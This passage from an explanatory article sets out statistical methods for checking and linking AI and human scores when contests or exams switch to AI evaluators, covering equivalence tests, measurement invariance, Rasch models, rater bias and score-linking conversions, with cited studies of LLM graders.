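On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models, including GPT-4o, passed with some form of prompting. Success also varied within tasks. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry. An organiser whose rubric has several criteria should therefore test each one.

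The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.2, an AI that does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items can count as beating the expert, given enough items, even if the expert does at least as well as the AI on 85%. An allowance makes sense for a researcher labelling data, who saves the money and is also the one affected by the errors. In a contest the errors affect the entrants, so an organiser should probably set the allowance at or near zero.

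The original test also requires the same group of people to score all the items, which is rare in large marking operations. Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human scores for each and replaces one with the AI's. The AI passes if the mixed panels agree almost as well as the all-human ones. By default, the AI may increase disagreement by 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and the AI may raise it to 0.44, so the mixed panels' agreement must be reliably above 0.56.

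Some evidence suggests that this test identifies accurate models. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But an AI that gives random answers can pass if the humans barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. They also note that no test based on human scores can fully avoid biases that the humans and the AI share.

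For a switch partway through, the bigger problem is that both tests check whether the AI is no worse than a human, not whether its scores are interchangeable with human scores. Suppose each human score has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the AI makes no random errors but scores every entry 3 points too low. With three humans, the AI would be closer than the left-out human to the other two on about 61% of entries. With enough entries, it would pass the original test even without an allowance. But if scores have a standard deviation of 12, its SMD is −0.25, well outside the usual limit.

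### How many entries to score twice

The sample size depends on how much the gap between the two evaluators varies from entry to entry. Suppose these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 score standard deviations, which is what two evaluators with equally spread scores and a correlation of about 0.75 would produce. Estimating the average difference to within 0.05 standard deviations at 95% confidence takes:

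n = (1.96 × 0.7 / 0.05)² ≈ 753 entries

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of entries. A weaker correlation also raises it:

| Margin of error, in score SDs | Entries needed if the correlation is about 0.75 | Entries needed if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 84 | 171 |
| 0.10 | 189 | 385 |
| 0.05 | 753 | 1,537 |

The 50 to 100 items that are enough for the alternative annotator test are too few here. With 100 entries and a correlation of 0.75, the margin of error is 0.14, almost as large as the SMD limit.

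Each subgroup that the organiser wants to judge separately needs its own 753 entries. If a group submits 5% of entries, a random sample would need about 15,000 entries to include 753 from that group, so oversampling the group is the only affordable way to study it. Modelling differences between groups is part of testing for measurement invariance.

In a small contest, fewer entries need scores from both evaluators. If there are only 400 entries and the organiser wants the average gap for those entries alone, a random 262 are enough for a margin of 0.05.

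### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result in an ordinary significance test doesn't prove that the evaluators are equally severe, because a small sample can produce one even when the difference is large. Suppose the AI is 0.15 standard deviations harsher than the humans on 50 double-scored entries, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.04. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the AI could still be a third of a standard deviation too harsh. An organiser who relied on this test would be more likely to approve the AI if fewer entries were double-scored.

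An equivalence test assumes that the human and AI average scores differ by an unacceptable amount unless the data show otherwise. The organiser first chooses the largest acceptable difference, for example 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out an AI that is harsher than the human by more than this limit, and another checks whether they rule out one that is more lenient by more than the limit. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the average scores count as equivalent. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.15 and 0.15.

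With the 50 entries, that interval runs from −0.31 to 0.01, so the AI fails. With 753 entries and an observed difference of −0.06, it runs from −0.10 to −0.02, so the AI passes, even though the difference is statistically significant in an ordinary test. The AI is almost certainly a little harsher, but not by enough to matter under the chosen limit.

An AI with no real difference in severity needs about 236 entries for a 90% chance of passing at a limit of 0.15. An AI that is really 0.10 too harsh needs about 1,680 for the same chance.

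The limit should depend on how many results a difference of that size would change. In the example with a cut score of 65, an organiser who would accept changed results for only 2% of entries needs a limit of about 0.055 standard deviations. Confirming that the difference between evaluators is within this limit takes about 1,750 double-scored entries, even if they are equally severe. Many organisers can't afford that, and it may be cheaper to use one evaluator for everyone.

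Equivalent averages don't rule out scale compression, so the organiser should also set limits for the ratio of the two standard deviations and for the share of entries whose pass or fail result changes. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test, which rejects an AI that raises agreement too much as well as one that lowers it. They designed it for studies where differences between annotators matter.

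### Trend scoring

When the switch comes between rounds, the new evaluator can re-score work from an earlier round, which is called trend scoring. TIMSS, an international study of maths and science in the fourth and eighth grades, uses trend scoring to check whether human scoring stays consistent between cycles.

*Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, a chapter by Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues in the study's 2023 technical report, describes the procedure. For each question repeated from 2019, each country's scorers re-scored 200 of its 2019 responses. Everyone who scored the repeated questions had to take part, and the scoring guides for those questions had to stay the same. The re-scoring ran alongside the main scoring, so it captured how people scored during the real work.

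Each country also had two people independently score 200 randomly chosen current responses per question, as a baseline for agreement. If the 2023 scorers agree with each other much more than with the 2019 scores, the standard has probably shifted.

TIMSS has not used this design to switch written answers from human to AI scoring. In 2023, computers scored about 80% of the questions, mostly by applying simple rules to multiple-choice, numerical and graphical answers, while people still scored the written answers. For 16 short written questions, neural networks checked the human scores, with average agreement between 78% and 94%. TIMSS validated its new automatic procedures for repeated questions by comparing each question's statistics in 2019 and 2023. This is weaker evidence than re-scoring the old responses, because the students may have changed too.

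An organiser who switches to AI between rounds can use the same design with the AI as the new scorer. The AI must not have learned from the responses it re-scores. This is easy to get wrong because last year's human-scored work is the obvious material for tuning. Texas, for instance, starts each exam season with software built on responses from an earlier administration. A language model may also have seen published entries in training, a problem Calderon and colleagues acknowledge with the public datasets in their own experiments.

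Some of this year's human graders should re-score the same work from last year. If they are also harsher than last year's graders, part of the AI's apparent harshness comes from a change in human standards. If the whole result depends on one essay, the organiser needs more than 200 responses, because 200 gives a margin of error of about 0.10 standard deviations under the earlier assumptions. TIMSS, by contrast, can combine evidence from many questions.

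Because old work can't reveal a change in the entrants, the organiser needs a double-scored sample from the current round as well.

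## Testing whether human and AI scores measure the same thing

Two evaluators can give the same work the same average score and still disagree about which qualities deserve a high score. People in different countries may similarly understand the same questionnaire item differently, so researchers test for measurement invariance before comparing average answers between countries. Organisers can adapt these tests to compare human and AI evaluators.

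### A model of one score

The tests rest on a simple model of a score:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the score and η is the entry's true quality, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept τ is the average score an evaluator gives to entries whose η is zero. The loading λ is the number of points the evaluator adds for each extra unit of quality, and ε is random error. Evaluators can differ in τ, λ and the usual size of their errors.

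The three faulty AI evaluators in the first example each violate the model in a different way. Let η be the number of points an entry is above or below average, so that an error-free human panel has τ = 70 and λ = 1. The AI that scores everything 8 points low has τ = 62. The compressed AI has λ = 0.5. The AI with random errors has an error standard deviation of 7.2 points, and because its scores spread no more widely than the humans', its loading must also be lower, at 0.8. On average, it gives 86 to an entry that deserves 90.

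### Four levels of invariance

Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same for both evaluators | What an organiser can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which rubric criteria go together | Patterns, such as whether both evaluators treat style and content as separate qualities |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences: a 10-point gap between two AI-scored entries means as much as a 10-point gap between two human-scored ones |
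| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Absolute scores: a 70 from the AI stands for the same quality, on average, as a 70 from a human |
| Strict | Also the amount of random error | The chance that an entry of a given quality passes or wins |

Scalar invariance, the usual meaning of measurement invariance, means that work of equal quality has the same expected score whether a human or the AI evaluates it. A ranking or pass mark that combines human and AI scores needs at least this level. Metric invariance is enough if humans scored one year, the AI scored the next, and the only question is whether the gap between two schools has grown.

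Strict invariance matters near a cut score. Suppose an entry deserves 62 and the cut score is 65. If human errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the entry passes 23% of the time. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 8, the entry passes 35% of the time, although both evaluators would give it 62 on average. An entry that deserves 68 is more likely to pass with human evaluators.

Human and AI scores can fail at the scalar level even when they rank work in almost the same order. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared human and AI marks on 20 handwritten university exams. The correlation was 0.97, but the AI's marks were 0.68 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.01. ChatGPT also marked 50 bioscience essays more generously than humans did in a study by Smith, Shore and Francis, according to Times Higher Education's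 *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). But *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), which used English essays from British school exams, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest. An organiser therefore can't rely on someone else's study to show even whether their own AI evaluator will score higher or lower than humans.

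### Testing each level

If the rubric has several criteria, the organiser can use confirmatory factor analysis, the standard method. It treats each criterion score as a separate x that depends on the same η, and fits the model to the human and AI scores together. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, sets out the usual sequence. The first version of the model lets the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, the second forces the loadings to be equal, and the third forces the intercepts to be equal too. A fourth version, for strict invariance, also forces the error variances to be equal. Each constraint makes the model fit a little worse. If the fit gets much worse at one step, the terms constrained at that step probably differ between the groups.

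Analysts often judge this by the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the model reproduces the observed relationships well. The water and energy study accepts a change in CFI of up to 0.01 at each step. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares survey answers across countries, allows almost 0.02 at the metric step and 0.01 after that. These limits are conventions, like those for QWK and SMD.

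*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate questionnaire answers from men and women, then tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way for both. The test failed at the scalar level, which requires equal intercepts. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural level and 0.953 at the metric level, but fell to 0.932 at the scalar level. The further drop to 0.931 at the strict level was small, but this does not establish strict invariance, because the strict model keeps the equal intercepts that had already worsened the fit. If scores from human and AI evaluators showed this pattern, it would suggest that both respond to quality equally strongly but that the AI is harsher on some criteria than on others.

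A failure at the metric step is more serious. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic AI use, takes it as a sign that some questions may mean different things to different groups. For example, an AI might take "originality" to mean unusual vocabulary.

These tests can miss differences between human and AI scoring when the two have scored different entries. Suppose the AI is 5 points harsher on every criterion, and all the criteria have equal loadings. The analysis will attribute the lower scores to worse entries, and the AI will pass at the scalar level. Similarly, if the AI compresses its scores uniformly, the analysis can attribute the narrower spread to entries that vary less in quality. The organiser needs to have both evaluators score the same entries, or at least assign entries to them at random, so that the two sets differ in average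 quality only by chance.

With shared entries, even a single overall score is enough to compare loadings, provided that two humans and the AI have all scored the work:

λ(AI) / λ(human) = covariance of AI and human scores / covariance of the two humans' scores

Covariance is the average product of two evaluators' distances from their own averages. If the two humans' scores have a covariance of 108 and the AI's scores have a covariance of 81 with either human's, the AI's loading is 81/108, or 0.75, of the humans'. A true difference of 10 points on the human scale becomes 7.5 points on the AI's. The formula assumes that the two humans have equal loadings and that no two evaluators share errors. If both humans are swayed by neat formatting and the AI isn't, the formula counts formatting as part of quality and makes the AI's scores look more compressed than they are.

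### The many-facet Rasch model

In a large marking operation, many graders each score a small part of the work, often on a scale with only a few categories. The many-facet Rasch model suits this situation. It separates the quality of the work from the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the evaluator:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − t(k)

- P(k) is the probability that the evaluator chooses category k, such as 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the category just below.
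- θ is the quality of the entry.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. High scores are harder to get on a difficult one.
- α is the evaluator's severity.
- t(k) is the threshold for category k, or how hard it is to move up from the category below.

All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Suppose θ is 1, δ and α are 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The log-odds are then 0.5, so an evaluator choosing between the two categories picks the higher one 62% of the time. An evaluator who is 1 logit more severe picks it 38% of the time, because the log-odds drop to −0.5.

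The Rasch model also requires some entries scored by both humans and the AI. If the AI has scored only entries that no human scored, adding 1 to its severity and 1 to the quality of each of those entries leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can't distinguish a harsh AI scoring good entries from a lenient AI scoring bad ones.

To place an AI on the human scale, the analyst first fits the equation to human ratings alone to estimate the quality of each entry and the difficulty of each criterion. The analyst then holds those values fixed and fits the AI's ratings, estimating only the AI's severity and its thresholds. The severity estimate shows where the AI would rank among the human evaluators, from most lenient to harshest.

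The equation assumes that every evaluator responds equally strongly to quality, so it has no loading. An AI with compressed scores breaks this assumption, but the problem won't show up in its severity estimate. The analyst has to check the model's fit or the thresholds, which will be unusually far apart if the AI avoids the ends of the scale.

### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used this method on 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The questionnaire's ten items range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it dehumanises a group, calls for violence or calls for genocide, and include one overall question about hate speech. The nine language models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B.

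The researchers first built a scale from the language models' ratings alone. Scores on this scale had a high rank correlation (0.916) with human scores across 5,990 comments. The milder items had similar spacing on both scales, but the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale, which suggests that language models need stronger evidence before agreeing with them.

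They then placed each language model on the human scale using 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. Low severity on this scale means that a rater calls comments hateful more readily. All nine language models were less severe than the median human, with severities from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If these two models had the same thresholds, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers on any item were about three times those of GPT-5.4. Across a larger set of 33 language models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

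A single severity figure doesn't show where human and AI raters disagree. All nine language models applied the overall hate speech label especially readily, but most agreed with the extreme items less readily than expected. One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of the human raters called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine language models. Another described violence against disabled people. Humans and language models were equally likely to call it violent, but 75% of humans and only one language model called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models read the extreme items more literally. The literal reading seems defensible in these two cases, but it still differs from the human one, and an organiser can't correct for that by adding a constant to every score.

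They also checked whether the answer categories worked. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than moving from "neither" to "agree", so the thresholds should rise in order. On the three extreme items, the language models' thresholds followed no consistent order. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence item (0.76, where 1 is perfect), so agreement among AI evaluators doesn't prove that a rating scale works. The disordered thresholds aren't clear evidence that the models differ from humans, because the collection's creators had already reduced those three items to two categories each for the human analysis. They did this for the genocide item because the human thresholds were faulty too.

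The severities also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most of the language models became more severe, and the change was statistically significant for the four least capable. For one of them, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. An AI's position on the human scale therefore applies only to that AI with the prompt used to measure it.

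### Fitting humans and AI separately

The Rasch model can also show whether the same work is hard for humans and AI to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to ratings from eight humans and another to ratings from 17 small language models. Both groups had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

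The fitted model gives an expected score for each rating, accounting for the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. The average distance between the actual and expected scores measures how hard a summary is to judge on that criterion. If three raters have expected scores of 4, 4 and 3 but give 5, 3 and 3, the average distance is 0.67.

The human and AI raters' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their measures of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Weak models and untrained raters partly explain the low correlation for quality. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest language models, that correlation rose to 0.69, while the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

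The mismatch was largest on consistency and coherence. A rating counted as hard for a group if its difficulty was above that group's median. By this measure, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the language models and 51% were hard for the humans. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the humans. Checking a summary against an article may be harder for a small language model than for a person, and people may disagree more about what makes a text coherent.

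The correlation of 0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one human panel's difficulty estimates would predict another's. With only three experts, the measure is bound to be noisy. The language models were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may behave differently. This design also can't show whether the AI is harsher than the humans, because each fit sets its own average severity to zero. An organiser who needs to know that should use the human-anchored fit.

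Separate fits are more useful for deciding which work should go to a person. Cong and colleagues tried to predict, from features such as length and the number of digits, which ratings would be easy for humans and hard for language models. Given one such rating and one other, their method could tell which was which 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too weak to route work on its own.

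### Differential rater functioning

An evaluator may be harsh towards only some entrants. Differential rater functioning means that an evaluator's severity changes with the group, the topic or the type of work, and an overall average can conceal it completely. Suppose the SMD is −0.20 for a tenth of entrants and +0.044 for the rest:

0.1 × (−0.20) + 0.9 × 0.044 ≈ 0.02

If scores have a standard deviation of 12, the AI takes 2.4 points off each entry from the smaller group and adds about half a point to everyone else's, yet the overall SMD is only 0.02, which almost any organiser would accept. If both groups average 70 and the cut score is 65, about 8 of every 100 entrants in the smaller group would fail because of the AI, and 1 or 2 of every 100 in the larger group would pass because of it.

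The organiser can check for this by subtracting the human score from the AI score on each double-scored entry, then comparing the groups' average differences. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 entries from the smaller group are enough to distinguish a difference of −0.20 from zero. A random sample of 250 entries would include about 25 from that group, so the margin of error would be 0.27.

Scale compression can look like differential rater functioning. If one group's work is 8 points weaker on average and the AI's loading is 0.5, the AI will halve the gap and appear to favour that group by 4 points. It would favour equally weak entries from any group in the same way. The organiser should compare entries of similar quality, using one set of human scores to match them and another to measure the AI's error. A group whose work is stronger than average still loses from compression, whatever its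 cause.

The analyst adds a term to the Rasch model for each combination of evaluator and group. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine language models and 14 groups that the comments targeted, and 82 of the 126 terms were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. For comments about Black people, the less capable models gave higher ratings than expected and the more capable ones generally gave lower ratings. With thousands of comments, even small differences become significant, so the size of each effect matters more than the number of significant terms.

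A more direct test is to rewrite the same answer in different styles. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with two language models and found that informal language and non-native phrasing severely lowered essay scores but made little difference in mathematics. The mathematics scores were nearly perfect in every style, so they had little room to vary, which may explain part of the difference. For essays, the organiser also has to decide whether phrasing is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. It may be reasonable to mark phrasing in a language exam, but probably not in a history exam.

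### Compression and style in undergraduate essays

Corsi and colleagues' study of 761 UK psychology assignments came out of OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project whose shorter report, *AI in University Assessment*, had appeared in May 2026. The assignments came from 125 volunteers at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, and human examiners had marked them for real degrees. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each of three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best prompt on the rest.

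The AI marks spread only 46% to 83% as widely as the human marks, depending on the language model and the university. The combined AI mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge assignments, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. When marking the same work again, GPT-5.4 gave an identical mark 84% of the time and the other two models did so at least 98% of the time, so the narrower spread was not random noise. Some prompts included a warning that AI markers bunch their marks in the middle and an instruction to use the full scale. These prompts did not improve any model's accuracy, and they made Claude's slightly worse.

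An organiser can't predict an AI's accuracy from the range of marks alone. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, an announcement of the May report, described the researchers' suspicion that the AI's accuracy differed between universities because their marks covered different ranges. The full paper found that different mixes of grades explained only 12% of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest came from less accurate marking of work within the same grade bands.

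The full paper also changes the finding on style. OpRaise had reported that the AI gave higher marks for length, vocabulary and complex sentences, while these features had little relation to human marks. In the full analysis, length and density of information were the strongest predictor of both human and AI marks, and varied vocabulary also predicted both. Only sentence complexity predicted AI marks but not human marks, and its effect was small. The published coefficients imply that an assignment one standard deviation above average in complexity gained about 0.9 marks out of 100 from the AI. All three universities' criteria included style, so rewarding it isn't necessarily a mistake, but the AI appears to weight it differently than human markers do.

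The writing features and the university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 32% to 36.5% for each of the three language models, compared with 11.1% for human marks. Human marks contain more random error, which no feature can predict. If two human markers' scores correlated at only 0.47, the lowest figure that Corsi and colleagues cite for compulsory units, the features and the university would explain about 24% of the variation the markers share, which is still less than for any of the language models.

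### Could regression to the mean explain the compression?

Corsi and colleagues measured compression by sorting assignments by their human mark. Very high or low marks are partly luck, so regression to the mean would produce some of the same pattern even if the AI had a loading of 1. Each assignment had only one final human mark, so the check that Sunkavalli made with pairs of human raters isn't possible here.

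Earlier research on human markers provides a substitute. Random error in the human marks lowers the apparent loading, which equals the true loading multiplied by the correlation between two human markers. The three language models had apparent loadings of 0.25 to 0.30. Their true loadings would be 0.27 to 0.32 if two human markers' scores had a correlation of 0.93, and 0.53 to 0.64 if the correlation were 0.47. Both ranges are well below 1.

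For an assignment with a human mark of 75, the average combined AI mark would be about 64. A second human would give it between 69 and 74 on average, so luck explains between 1 and 6 points of the 11-point gap. Luck could explain all of the compression only if the correlation between human markers were 0.30 or less. That can't be ruled out, because the same earlier research found weaker agreement on optional units.

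Another check needs only one human mark per assignment. If the AI had a loading of 1, two assignments whose AI marks differed by 10 points would differ by at most 10 points in their human marks on average, and by less if the AI marks contained random error. At Cambridge the human marks differed by about 14 points, so the AI was compressing the scale there, though this estimate is rough because it combines a measure of spread from 27 assignments with a rank correlation from 106 others. At the other two universities the difference was about 7 points, which either compression or noise could produce.

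Regression to the mean therefore exaggerates the compression in this study but probably doesn't explain most of it. An organiser can avoid this uncertainty by getting a second human score for part of the sample and using the covariance formula.

### Whether humans are the right standard

All of these tests compare the AI with human evaluators, who are also imperfect. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five people independently marked short physics essays, and pairs of markers differed by an average of 6.84 marks out of 100. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) covers a computer science exam with 570 students and two human graders per paper. The 20 human graders' average totals differed by up to 6.55 points, although part of that may reflect which papers each grader received. The best AI grader was no less accurate on the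 papers whose human graders disagreed most, so it didn't seem to reproduce their inconsistency.

AI scores sometimes differ from human scores because the humans are wrong. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models graded homework more strictly than human graders. A question-by-question comparison showed that, in most of these disagreements, the humans had missed real errors. The difference would still count against the AI in a test of scalar invariance.

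Suppose human graders take 3 points off essays for non-native phrasing, which the rubric doesn't count, and the AI takes off none. If the AI takes over halfway, non-native writers in the second half get 3 points more than equally good non-native writers in the first. I think it would be better to re-score the first half with the AI, provided the AI is otherwise sound, because then nobody receives the penalty. Tuning the AI to copy the penalty would also make the halves comparable, but it would extend the bias to the second half.

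Before doing that, the organiser has to establish that the human graders are the biased ones. A test for differential rater functioning and Sachdeva and Boudol's results on target groups show only that the two evaluators treat a group differently, not which one is biased. The organiser can settle this by rewriting answers in different styles and giving every version to both the human graders and the AI. The content is the same in each version, so a consistent change in an evaluator's scores must come from its response to style. For disagreements about content, a small panel of experts can apply the rubric without seeing either score.

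A bias that humans and the AI share is harder to find. If both reward padding equally, their scores can pass the tests for all four levels of invariance and still rank the longest essay first.

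## Putting human and AI scores on one scale

If human and AI evaluators reward much the same qualities, the organiser can link their scores by converting one set to the other's scale. The methods come from testing organisations, which have long had to compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam.

Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, reserves the word "equating" for test versions that cover the same content and differ only in difficulty. After successful equating, a candidate can expect the same score from either version. If the content differs, the scores can be put on the same scale, but they aren't interchangeable. Linking an AI's scores to a human panel's probably falls between these cases, since the two rarely measure exactly the same things.

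### Three conversions

Suppose a human panel and an AI have scored the same entries. The human scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 12, and the AI scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 8.

Mean-offset linking adds the difference between the averages to every AI score:

linked score = AI score + (human average − AI average)

An AI score of 77 becomes 82, and 53 becomes 58. This assumes that the AI scores 5 points lower than human evaluators everywhere on the scale.

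Linear linking matches the spread as well as the average:

linked score = human average + (human SD / AI SD) × (AI score − AI average)

The standard deviation of the human scores is 1.5 times that of the AI scores. An AI score of 77 is 12 points above the AI's average, so it converts to 18 points above the human average of 70, or 88. An AI score of 53 converts to 52. The method assumes that the gap between the evaluators changes at a steady rate along the scale, as it would if the AI compressed all scores evenly.

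Equipercentile linking matches ranks. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) gives the general formula, which in this case is:

linked score = F(human)⁻¹[F(AI)(AI score)]

F(AI) is the share of AI scores at or below a given score, and F(human)⁻¹ finds the human score with the same share at or below it. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, 77 is at the 93rd percentile of AI scores and 88 is at the 93rd percentile of human scores, so 77 becomes 88, as with linear linking. But if the human panel rarely scores above 85, and 85 is its 93rd percentile, 77 becomes 85. With this method, the gap between AI and human scores can vary in any way, as long as the ranks correspond.

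Kolen illustrates the difference with two versions of a 40-question maths test that more than 3,000 students took. A 20 on the second version matched a 17 on the first, while a 25 matched a 23. Linear linking gave similar results in the middle of the scale but different ones at the extremes, and contests usually pick their winners from the top.

The more flexible methods need more data. If human and AI scores have a correlation of 0.75 and 100 entries are double-scored, the 95% margin of error for an offset is about 1.6 points at every score. For linear linking, it is 1.7 points at the AI's average but 2.9 points at 77, because an error in the slope matters more further from the average. With only 30 entries, the margin at 77 is 5.2 points, almost as large as the 6-point difference between the two methods there. Equipercentile linking needs even more entries, and Kolen recommends smoothing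 out the bumps that a limited sample produces. Sometimes the error is so large that it is better not to link the scores at all.

Linear linking can also produce scores beyond the end of the scale. In the example, any AI score above 85 converts to more than 100. If the organiser caps these scores at 100, the best AI-scored entries will tie.

### Linking is different from predicting

An organiser could instead use regression to predict the score a human would have given. The regression slope is the linear slope multiplied by the correlation between human and AI scores. If the correlation is 0.6, the slope falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and an AI score of 77 becomes about 81 instead of 88.

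These predictions have the smallest average error relative to the human scores, but they bunch in the middle, with a standard deviation of 7.2 instead of 12. If a prize requires a score that 10% of human-scored entries reach, only about 1.6% of AI-scored entries will reach it. Regression is therefore a poor way to rank AI-scored entries against human-scored ones.

Linear linking gives both groups the same share of high scores, but it also stretches the AI's random errors. If two humans' scores have a correlation of 0.75, an entry that one human scored 88 would get about 83.5 from another human on average. An entry with a linked AI score of 88 would get only about 80.8 from a human. The AI-scored winners would tend to be weaker than the human-scored ones, and some stronger AI-scored entries would miss out. Changing the slope can't give both equal shares of winners and equally deserving winners.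 Achieving both requires a more accurate AI or several independent scores for each entry.

### Which entries to link on

All three methods compare two sets of scores for the same entries, or for two groups that differ only by chance. After a mid-queue switch, adjusting the AI-scored half until its average matches the human-scored half can be unfair, because one half may contain stronger entries. Kolen describes the same problem in testing. When an exam board gives every sitting the same average, candidates who sit the exam alongside stronger ones get lower scores than they would in a weaker group.

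The double-scored entries must also have the same mix of entry types as the whole set. Suppose the AI scores essays 2 points lower than humans do and technical reports 8 points lower, and the contest has equal numbers of each, so the average offset is 5 points. If three-quarters of the double-scored entries are essays, the organiser will estimate the offset at 3.5. Even adding the correct 5 points to every AI score would leave essays 3 points too high and reports 3 points too low, so in this case the organiser should link the two types separately.

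When the switch comes between rounds, the organiser can either have the new evaluator re-score old work or compare randomly equivalent groups of entrants. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found similar error with both designs on written-answer tests. With an AI, re-scoring old work is usually the easier option because it requires no new entrants.

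An exam with a multiple-choice section offers another route. The State Bar of California's *Information for Unsuccessful Applicants* (2025) explains how the state's bar exam converts essay scores to the scale of its multiple-choice section, to allow for differences in question difficulty and grading between sittings. For July 2025 the conversion was:

scaled written score = 3.99 × raw written score − 328.79

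A raw score of 431 became about 1,391, just above the pass mark of 1,390. An exam that switched from human graders to an AI for its essays could convert scores the same way, because the switch doesn't affect the multiple-choice scores. This would work only if candidates who do equally well on multiple choice write equally good essays before and after the switch, which is doubtful if candidates write differently for an AI.

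### Linking twelve AI judges to human scores

Sunkavalli's study shows how much linking can achieve with real AI evaluators. It covered 2,377 essays in two languages: 1,400 American school essays and 977 Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, a national school exam. Twelve language models from four providers each scored the Brazilian essays three times, and eleven of them did the same for the American essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, but added the linking tests afterwards.

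On the Brazilian essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Scoring an essay repeatedly and averaging the results made a model more consistent but did not bring its scores closer to the human level.

The offsets also didn't carry over between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model more lenient than the human reference on the Brazilian essays, but on the American essays it scored an average of 19% of the scale below the trained raters. Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores changed the models' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations. An organiser who changes the rubric's format should therefore re-estimate the offset.

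Sunkavalli then linked each model to the human scores using up to 100 randomly chosen essays (the anchors) and tested the result on 400 others. The table gives the average error across the models, measured as the square root of the average squared gap between AI and human scores. It also gives the pass and fail errors of Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe models, at a cut score of 600.

| Method, with 100 anchors | Average error, all models | Nova Lite fails, though the reference passes | Nova Lite passes, though the reference fails |
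|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

A few anchors gave most of the benefit. An offset from 10 anchors reduced the error to 167, and an offset from 30 reduced it to 162. But even with 100 anchors, Nova Lite's result was wrong for 26% of all essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

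An offset could only ever solve part of the problem. Differences in overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the models' scores, and an offset removes these. Another 14.3% came from models disagreeing about particular essays, which no conversion of the scale can fix. The same limit applies to any two evaluators. If their scores follow identical bell curves and the cut score is at the median, the share of entries on which they reach different results is:

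arccos(correlation) / π

This is 33% for a correlation of 0.5, 23% for 0.75 and 14% for 0.9, however well the organiser has linked the scales.

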